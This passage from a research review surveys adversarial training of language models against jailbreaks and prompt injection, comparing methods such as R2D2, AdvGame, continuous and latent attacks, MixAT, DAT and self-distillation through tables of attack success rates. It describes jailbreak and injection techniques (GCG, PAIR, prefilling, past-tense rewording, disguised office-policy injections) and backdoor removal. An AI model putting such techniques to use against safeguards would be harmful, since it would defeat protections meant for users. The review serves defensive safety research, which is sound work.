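Bullwinkel and colleagues addressed this by training the attacker on its own first. Over three runs, this lowered the average success rate of WildJailbreak prompts against the finished defender from 32.1% to 21.8%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the runs without this step varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Even the defenders that faced an untrained attacker improved a great deal on the original model, whose rate was 85.9%.

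A larger attacker also seemed to help. The table compares 7-billion-parameter Qwen defenders trained against attackers of two sizes. The last column shows how many harmless but jailbreak-like requests each model answered.

| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
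| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer on all four tests. But it also refused more harmless requests, so some of its safety may come from general caution. There was only one run for each attacker size, and the differences on DAN and WildGuardTest are small enough to be due to chance.

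All four tests use fixed prompts, which no defender can make weaker, so the lower rates reflect a real improvement in handling those prompts. But Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on the finished defenders, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain under one. They also compare their defenders with AdvGame's, using scores copied from Paulus and colleagues. This comparison is unreliable because the same original Qwen model scores 18.8% on HarmBench in one paper and 31.6% in the other.

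Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers repeated themselves, a familiar problem. Asked for eight attacks on each of several goals, an attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording slightly increased the variety, mostly by replacing the novel with a documentary or a training course, and cut the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. With a second technique, which stabilised the randomness of the wording, the attacker still used novels as a pretext. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new words.

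This narrowness may explain why DAN prompts, which work differently, still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both defenders. Because the attacker used only a few kinds of attack, further training might have overfitted the defender to them, so Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off. Levelling off shows that this attacker has stopped improving, but other attackers may still find attacks that work.

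### One-step attacks on models that score text

Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier for models that score text. Retrievers and rerankers score passages for a search engine, and reward models score replies to train a chatbot. An attack works if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one, or a bad reply outscores a good one, so nobody has to decide what counts as harmful.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained text scoring models on several weak attacks. One makes a random edit, such as a typo or a repeated word. HotFlip uses a gradient to choose a token to replace, and content injection inserts an unrelated sentence. Each training example had a single step of one attack, while the tests allowed up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each step. The tests also included an attack not used in training,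 masked-word swaps, in which a second language model suggests plausible replacements. The table shows the success rates for a selection of models.

| Model | Training attack | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-word swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
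| Reranker | Combination | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Reward model | Injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Here, single-step training avoided the failure seen with FGSM. Training the reward model on one-step HotFlip made it harder to attack with hundreds of HotFlip steps. It also made the model more resistant to random edits, which don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the whole gain. The attacks still succeeded most of the time, though, and HotFlip succeeded against a retriever in every case, however the retriever was trained. At best, training raised the average number of edits needed to attack the retriever from 16 to 24.

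Training against one attack gave uneven protection against others. HotFlip training did not protect the reranker against inserted sentences, and injection training made it slightly easier to attack with edits. For reward models, the protection extended more widely to other attacks. Training on the combined attacks gave the broadest protection, but masked-word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time against the reward model trained this way.

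Tamber and colleagues also varied the strength of training, but they did this by adjusting the weight of the adversarial loss or the size of the perturbation, not by searching longer for a better attack. Giving HotFlip more weight didn't reliably help against injection. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of attacks matters, but it doesn't show whether a stronger attacker in training would have worked better. It does show that testing with a weak attacker is misleading. When they cut the test attack's search to 128 steps with 64 candidates per step, training against random edits seemed to protect a retriever much more than it did under the full search.

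Tamber and colleagues' last experiment used a different kind of attacker, a chatbot in training. A chatbot that learns from a reward model's scores will exploit any mistakes in them, so it acts as an attacker that trains against a finished model. The finished AdvGame and AdvGRPO defenders were never tested against such an attacker. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on scores from an ordinary reward model and another on scores from a reward model trained on the combination of attacks. Another language model preferred the second chatbot's replies in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the second chatbot also drifted less from its original behaviour.

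## Cheap attacks on a model's internal representations

The attackers in R2D2, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all have to produce real text, which makes them slow. GCG, for example, has to test many candidate prompts at every step because gradients only roughly predict which token swaps will help. An attacker who edits the model's internal representations can skip this trial and error, so the attack takes much less computation, and it can still be stronger than a search over text.

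### From tokens to vectors

A language model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer then updates these vectors using information from other tokens. The vocabulary is finite, so real prompts occupy only scattered points in the space of possible vectors. An attacker with access to the embeddings can also use the points in between, which nobody can reach by typing.

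Let E(x) be the embeddings of a prompt x, and let t be the harmful reply that the attacker wants. The attacker adds a change δᵢ, no longer than ε, to the vector of each token i:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log f_\theta\big(t \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

This is much like the inner maximization in adversarial training on images, with embeddings in place of pixel values. PGD therefore works here too, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

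Robustness to this attack should carry over to another real prompt x′ if x′ has as many tokens as x and each of its embeddings lies within ε of the one it replaces. In that case x′ is one of the points available to the attacker, so

$$L(\theta, E(x'))\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, E(x)+\delta)$$

The inequality helps only if the search gets close to the maximum, and it doesn't cover prompts outside the permitted distance. If ε is small, there may be no other real prompt within that distance. Any protection against real attacks then depends on how well the training generalises, which only experiments can show.

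### First results

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that training against attacks on a model's embeddings often makes it more robust to text attacks too. They kept R2D2's overall approach but replaced its GCG attacks with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. One version, continuous adversarial training (CAT), mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Another, CAPO, instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

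R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, and the ten continuous steps take 20. The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests. The AutoDAN attack evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Model | Continuous training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
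| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

GCG succeeded much less often on every model after training, although the training never used a real suffix. The attacks used in training caused this drop, since the same fine-tuning without them lowered GCG's success on Gemma by only 2.5 points. PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still worked well on two of the models trained with CAT.

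Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the gains, which include robustness to AutoDAN and PAIR, attacks that don't follow gradients. When Xhonneux and colleagues let the continuous attack change the embeddings without limit, it also broke every model, as expected if gradients aren't masked. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models, which weakens this evidence.

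A better search didn't make up for narrow training data. The harmful requests in training were mostly commands, and the researchers noticed that their models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests when they were phrased politely. The models did this with harmless requests too.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the network. Their attacker shifts the vectors at four layers spread through the model. They expected these layers to represent text more abstractly, so that training there would do more to remove the harmful behaviour itself. They tested the result with direct requests and five attacks:

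- PAIR;
- GCG;
- AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based search for tokens;
- prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply;
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, combined here with GCG.

One experiment on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters compared refusal training alone with refusal training under attacks on both the embeddings and the deeper layers. Adding the attacks cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%, prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. Training with the attacks took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took an estimated 6,500 times as much or more.

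Sheshadri and colleagues also report that latent attacks help to remove backdoors when the developer doesn't know the trigger. This makes sense, because an attacker who can alter the model's internal representations can push it towards the bad behaviour without finding the trigger, which a red team that writes prompts would have to do.

### Search and coverage

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two ways in which this kind of training can fall short. Let ℓ(x) be the worst loss within the permitted distance of a prompt x, and let ℓ̂(x) be the loss that the attack actually finds there. The developer wants ℓ to be low on average over all the harmful prompts that people might write. Training lowers ℓ̂ on n particular prompts. The difference between these averages is

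$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x)]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i)}_{\text{coverage}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(x_i)-\hat\ell(x_i)\big)}_{\text{search}}$$

Uesato and colleagues call the search term obscurity. A stronger attack around the same prompts reduces only this term, while a more representative set of prompts reduces the coverage term. Continuous and latent training mainly improve the search. Rewording a prompt in the past tense changes several words at once, so the new prompt can lie well outside the area searched.

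*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) improved coverage by starting some of its continuous attacks from paraphrases. A language model rewrites harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies, and the attacker then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten prompts. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 40 HarmBench requests. The last column counts a request as broken if it succeeded directly or through any of six attacks.

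| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Continuous attacks only | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Both, in separate batches | 10% | 25% | 20% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

Training on continuous attacks protected the model against GCG but not against PAIR, and training on paraphrases did the opposite. Neither alone gave much protection against an attacker who could choose the method. Across the four main models, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% to 92.5% of requests after continuous training alone, and on 7.5% to 25% after MixAT. The training attacks also had to be updated as the model changed. When Dékány and colleagues computed all of them in advance on the original Llama 3, the share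 of requests on which at least one attack succeeded after MixAT rose from 25% to 52.5%.

Some of these numbers are noisy. In three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded was 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. The three results for MixAT on the same base model were all between 12.5% and 17.5%, so MixAT's advantage is real, though the size of that advantage is uncertain. But MixAT also reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama 3 answered from 98% to 40%. Training with continuous attacks alone reduced it to 48.4%.

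Hu and colleagues' own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), gets its extra prompts from a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but this kind can fill in any missing part of a text. The researchers gave it the opening of a harmful reply and had it fill in prompts that might have produced it, 1,000 for each of 100 harmful goals. For each goal, they kept the 16 prompts that worked best on the model they wanted to defend, and ran continuous attacks around them.

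Removing each half of the method in turn shows what it contributes. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 JailbreakBench requests. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
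| Continuous attacks only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |

Each half of the method alone left 88% of requests open to some attack, and the two together left 36%. This is the clearest evidence that search and coverage are separate problems. But almost all of the improvement over continuous training is against inpainting, the attack that resembles DAT's training data. The other attacks combined broke at most 17% of requests after continuous training and at most 18% after DAT. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with past-tense and translated requests, but they tested neither.

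More generated prompts did help, but only if they were effective. In a separate experiment, going from one prompt per goal to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

### A search area that contains real text

Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average embedding length. Penman (2026) reports in *Semantic Overlays* that neighbouring tokens in Qwen3.5-9B are about 1.15 average lengths apart. If the spacing is similar in other models, Xhonneux and colleagues' attacker could not have turned one token into another, and the protection against GCG came from generalisation.

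Penman used a much larger limit to strengthen a defence against prompt injection. The defence trains small adapters that adjust the model's internal vectors wherever the text comes from an untrusted source, such as a web page, so that the model reads the text without following instructions in it. The model's own parameters don't change. The adapters stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but GCG, with full access to the parameters, still succeeded on 36 of 50 test items (72%).

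Penman first tried training the adapters on collections of GCG attacks. Each attack took minutes to compute, and the adapters learned to block the ones they were trained on. GCG's success rate fell to 28% at its lowest and then rose again. Penman concludes that GCG is "too slow and too weak" to use inside training.

The replacement, an idea from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, is a continuous attacker that starts over at every training step. It can move each embedding in the injected text by up to twice the average embedding length. Two vectors of average length can't be further apart than that, so in practice the attacker can turn any token into any other. It can also add up to 50 tokens, and it searches for up to 600 steps. After about three hours of training on eight processors, GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 items (14%).

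The sample is small, with a 95% interval from 7% to 26%, but the improvement is well beyond chance. GCG no longer broke 32 of the 36 items it had broken before. Training for another 100 steps didn't help, and the items that failed afterwards were mostly different ones.

The strings GCG finds lie inside the area the continuous attacker searched, so the seven failures need an explanation. The attacker may have missed the worst points, or training may not have lowered the loss enough at those points. Robustness on the training passages also may not fully carry over to the test items, which were new to the adapters.

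A very large search area can also make a model less precise. Penman asked the model to copy passages of random tokens, and the share it copied perfectly fell from 92.7% to 28.0%, but it copied natural text about as well as before. Penman thinks including copying tasks among the attacked examples might fix this, but hasn't tested it.

The training mostly improved the search for planted instructions. A different attacker, trained with reinforcement learning and given ten attempts per item, beat an earlier version of the hardened adapters on 83.6% of items, according to automated judges. Penman read these cases and found that the model had followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4% of items. Most of the attacks planted false statements instead of commands. The adapters don't train the model to doubt what it reads, so a stronger search for instructions would do little against these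 attacks.

### Recovering after a bad start

A model can also learn too little from a good attack. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) gave models the first few tokens of a harmful reply and let them continue. A Qwen model trained with DAT almost always refused when it wrote the whole reply itself, but it no longer refused directly when given the first eight tokens of a harmful reply. It seldom gave harmful help in those cases, and mostly stopped abruptly or repeated itself.

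They trace this to DAT's training objective, which raises the probability of one fixed refusal and lowers that of one harmful reply. The model therefore learns little about how to continue a reply that begins any other way. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the DAT model's replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical.

Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, answers an attacked prompt. The other, the teacher, is given the original request without the attack, and sometimes also an instruction to refuse. When the student gives a harmful answer, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each token, so the student gets feedback partway through the answer.

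Let r(w) be the probability that a model eventually refuses after the reply has begun with the words w. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$|r_{\text{student}}(w)-r_{\text{teacher}}(w)|\;\le\;\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

where K(w) is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two copies' continuations differ. If K is 0.02, for instance, the refusal probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This is useful only if the teacher itself would recover, and the loss used in practice only approximates K.

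The table shows success rates on JailbreakBench and the share of harmless XSTest questions answered.

| Model | Training | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None added | 92% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ASD | 3% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DAT, then ASD | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
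| Llama 3 8B | None added | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, some of ASD's advantage may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. The Llama result is more convincing because both defended models answered about the same number of harmless questions. But the researchers chose that version of the ASD model for its low attack success on the same harmful requests used in this test.

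Better recovery probably isn't the main reason for the gains. On Llama, the ASD and DAT models gave harmful help equally often after eight tokens of a harmful reply (9%), and the DAT model explicitly refused more often (16% compared with 6%). ASD also trained on real prompts found with all the attacks in the test, including PAIR, whereas DAT's training used neither PAIR nor GCG. ASD therefore covered more attacks than DAT, in addition to training the model to respond differently to each attack. Finding those prompts took about 228,000 attempts per round, so the method now requires a lot of compute.

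Measured robustness here also depends on the strength of the test attack. Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 8% for PAIR on the Llama model trained with DAT, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues later reached 38% with their version of PAIR. On a public Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, the rates were 15% and 56%, respectively.

### One step or many

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the closest equivalent of FGSM training, a single step of size ε on the embeddings. Gemma did not collapse. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% after one-step training and to 17.5% after ten-step training, a difference of only four requests. The one-step model did slightly worse on general knowledge questions.

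The experiment used one small model, and GCG was the only attack it was tested with. Checking for catastrophic overfitting would have required a long continuous attack on the one-step model. GCG is a less direct check because it uses gradients to shortlist tokens, so misleading gradients could weaken it.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained under milder conditions than those in which image classifiers collapse. They used a small ε, and their ten-step CAPO training lasted just 360 updates. A collapse might still occur with a limit as large as Penman's.

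Dékány and colleagues found some evidence that a shortened search can be enough for training. When they added prompts from 100-step GCG runs to MixAT's training, the success rate of 500-step GCG attacks on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. However, they didn't compare different search lengths in training.

Hu and colleagues varied the number of continuous steps, but they also varied the weight on preserving ordinary behaviour, to map the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. And their attack has practically no distance limit, so extra steps let it move further from the original prompt as well as search more thoroughly.

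## The argument from images to language models, premise by premise

Researchers often point to image classifiers when they warn against training language models on weak attacks. Their comparison amounts to the following argument:

1. Training rewards a model for withstanding particular attacks, not the whole threat.
2. The attacks in safety training fall well short of the worst that the threat allows.
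3. A model can withstand those attacks without being robust.
4. Training tends to produce models of this kind.
5. So good results against the training attacks say little about stronger ones.

How little they say depends on a ratio. Let R mean that a model is robust, and S that it withstands its training attacks. By Bayes' theorem, learning that S is true multiplies the odds of R by

$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(S\mid \text{not } R)}$$

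A robust model withstands nearly every attack, so the numerator is close to 1. If almost every fragile model also passes, the denominator is close to 1 too, and a pass barely changes the odds that the model is robust. If only one fragile model in ten passes, a pass raises those odds about tenfold. With image classifiers, a near-perfect score could be a bad sign. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, accuracy under FGSM doubled to 86.7% while accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

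### What training rewards

Training can reward a model only for how it handles the inputs developers give it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025) that adversarial training therefore requires developers to know in advance which changes an attacker may make. Nobody can list every jailbreak, so developers train against the ones they know, and attackers look for others.

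Some newer safety training doesn't target particular attacks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules and training it to work through them before it answers. A reward model with access to the same rules scores the replies, so training rewards following the rules, whatever trick a prompt contains. But the reward model scores replies only to prompts in the training set. Knowing the rules may well help with other prompts, though the reward doesn't measure this.

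Deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful also takes judgement, whereas an image label is usually either right or wrong. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no formal loss function can express harmfulness. Developers instead use another language model as the judge, and many judges count any reply other than a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless. Training can therefore fail because of a weak judge as well as weak attacks. In AdvGame, replacing the pairwise judge with one that scored replies individually tripled the success rate of HarmBench requests.

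### How far short the attacks fall

For images, the threat can be defined by a single number, ε, which limits how much an attacker may change the image. Rando and colleagues explain that such a limit made sense because the correct label depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier when it answers "dog", so the change must be small enough that the image still shows a cat. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no similar reason to limit the prompt.

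Almost any text could be an attack on a language model, but there is no agreed rule for which prompts count. For example, if a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns nothing new, and few people would call that a jailbreak.

Nobody can say what the worst prompt is, but any stronger attack that succeeds puts a lower limit on how far the training attacks fall short of it. Nasr and colleagues' search against Meta SecAlign and the stronger version of Shade both revealed a large shortfall. Nobody knows how much more damage a still better attacker could do. Researchers used exact verification to find the worst case for small digit classifiers, but nobody can do the same for a language model.

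Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that an attack with full access to an undefended image classifier almost always breaks it, whatever its size. Automated attacks on language models usually succeeded well under 100% of the time, even when the models had no defence. Later in 2025, however, Nasr and colleagues broke some undefended models every time.

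Nasr and colleagues think that image research gave the field the wrong expectations. In ordinary computer security, the best attacks come mainly from people who study one system closely. Image classifiers were unusual because a short program that needed little compute could break defences better than any person. Researchers then built similar programs for language models and found them slow, compute-heavy and hard to tune.

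The claim that training attacks are weak is, if anything, better supported for text than for images, but nobody can measure how weak they are.

### Passing without being robust

A model can learn to recognise a fixed set of prompts, or it can change enough that they no longer work on it, as seems partly to have happened with Gemini 2.5 and injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. But training doesn't change the prompts themselves, so the degenerate minimum, in which a model learns to make the attack produce weaker examples, doesn't apply to a chatbot trained on a fixed list of red-team conversations.

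That narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a model needs only one way to pass without becoming robust. The model that Klerings and colleagues trained on harmful commands answered none of the commands in their test, but it answered 85% of the same requests when they were phrased as conditionals. This didn't require any attack to become weaker.

An automated attacker in the training loop could in principle weaken during training, but there is still no clear case of this. The AdvGame attacker kept much of its strength against the original model, and the R2D2 results are ambiguous.

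Another objection is that detecting an attack may be enough to defend a chatbot. A chatbot that detects a jailbreak can refuse to answer, whereas an image classifier that detects something odd about a photograph of guacamole must still label it guacamole. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers hold this view and think jailbreaks may be the easier problem, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context.

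Schwinn and colleagues see a related advantage in the content of a language model's reply, which a second model can read. An image classifier outputs only a label, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a filter has nothing to inspect. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that attackers had broken filters for adversarial images even when the filter's parameters were secret. But early results for text were more promising, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) suggested that filtering might work better there than it had in vision.

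Filters help, but a filter that looks for a signature fails when the attacker removes it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the injections that got past filters looked like routine office messages. One presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduled meetings. A filter that blocked messages like this would also block many real ones. Checking outputs has a different weakness. Rando and colleagues describe how an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so that no single answer looks harmful.

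### Reasoning about safety rules

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training tends to find fragile solutions. Most of the image classifiers that collapsed under FGSM training started from random parameters and learned only from the training images. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before safety training begins. It may already represent what makes a request harmful, so a few thousand examples of refusals may be enough to connect that knowledge to its behaviour.

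Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, tested whether a model has the knowledge it needs to refuse disguised harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 to refuse plain harmful requests, then tried four kinds of disguise that were not in the training data. When the 8-billion-parameter model always chose its most likely next token, requests phrased in the past tense succeeded 50% of the time and persuasive appeals 92%. The researchers then sampled 64 replies to each prompt and counted the attack as a failure if any reply was safe, which lowered the success rates to 20% and 32%. They conclude that the model has enough knowledge to refuse, but that refusal training doesn't reliably elicit it.

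The test is very easy to pass, though. A model that refused at random 3% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 replies with probability 1 − 0.97⁶⁴, or about 86%. The result shows that the model can still refuse disguised requests, but it doesn't show that the model understands them.

Their second experiment is better evidence. They had GPT-4o reason through each harmful request under written guidelines and kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then trained Llama on both the reasoning and the refusals. They left the guidelines out of the training prompts, so the model had to learn them. The table compares attack success rates after this training and after ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests.

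| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Persona prompts | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Neither kind of training included any of the disguises, and both produced models that almost never answered an undisguised request. Reasoning still lowered the success rate of the four fixed disguises by an average of about 45 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger. This counts against any general claim that training on a narrow set of attacks must teach the model a shortcut, because the result depends on what the model learns to produce as well as on which attacks it is trained on.

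Even so, PAIR, the only attack in the table that adapts to the model, still succeeded more than half the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of its successes relied on invented roles or scenarios. They added a guideline about these to the prompt, and PAIR's success rate fell to 14% and 4%. This is a large improvement, but they wrote the guideline in response to an attack they had already seen.

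The results depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning. With a version of DeepSeek's R1 instead of GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 18% of plain harmful requests, more than after refusal training. Extra guidelines on things like the user's intent reduced this to 2%.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with two that act on a model's internal representations, using Llama 3 8B. Persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, 4% with Circuit Breakers and 2% with latent adversarial training, although the last also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker beat Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request, so a low attack success rate on a few known disguises doesn't rule out complete failure against another attacker.

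OpenAI similarly reports that deliberative alignment, which it used on its o-series models, generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. In one example, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, identifies it as an attempt to trick the model, and refuses. But past-tense rewording worked on at least half of the requests to o1-mini, o1-preview and later o3.

Zaremba and colleagues studied how longer reasoning affects attacks on models, without adversarial training on the tasks they tested. In one task, o1-mini and o1-preview had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning. The same happened when the attacker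 planted instructions in a web page.

With harmful requests, the attack success rate often didn't fall, because an automated attacker kept finding wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who with more time can apply a clear law better but can't fix a vague one. Many real safety rules are vague, which limits how far the arithmetic result carries over.

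Two follow-up studies found further limits on the robustness benefit of extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the benefit fades when attackers have access to gradients or can use images as well as text, but argues that extra reasoning can still help in those cases. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning stayed hidden. If attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning made the models less robust.

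There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread from narrow training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the reinforcement-learning data for a model at OpenAI with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computation, and significantly worse on three. When the new conversations covered only health, the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating in code.

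The broader version of this training also made the model harder to steer towards bad behaviour with hostile prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not isolated the cause. Resisting such prompts is also an easier test than resisting an attacker who keeps optimising prompts against the finished model.

### Adversarial training at different scales

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the image lesson in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it flips a correct answer, so no one has to judge whether an output is harmful.

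Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than another that was more than 50 times smaller.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers used GCG to attack the current model on 200 new examples. They added the attacked examples to a growing pool and trained on a mixture of pool and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. The models also resisted a stronger version of the same attack, which FGSM-trained classifiers fail to do. Adversarial training in language models therefore doesn't have to fail the way FGSM training did.

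However, GCG is a fairly strong attack. Howe and colleagues also trained models on a much weaker one, which adds ten random tokens to the prompt and keeps trying new ones until the attack succeeds. This training reduced GCG's success rate against the small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped the larger models less, so most of the vulnerability remained.

The attack's position in the prompt also affected robustness. The training attacks always came at the end. When the researchers inserted the adversarial tokens nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected, so greater size helped models generalise only to threats similar to the one they were trained on.

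Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results follow a curve of roughly the form

$$A \propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

at every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and the researchers think defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, facing an attack they had trained against.

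### Whether language models collapse

Nobody seems to have reported catastrophic overfitting in a language model. Training on fixed prompts shouldn't cause it, because changes in the model don't alter the prompts, whereas they can make FGSM produce ineffective perturbations. A model can still overfit to fixed prompts, but its robustness to other attacks should then level off or decline gradually.

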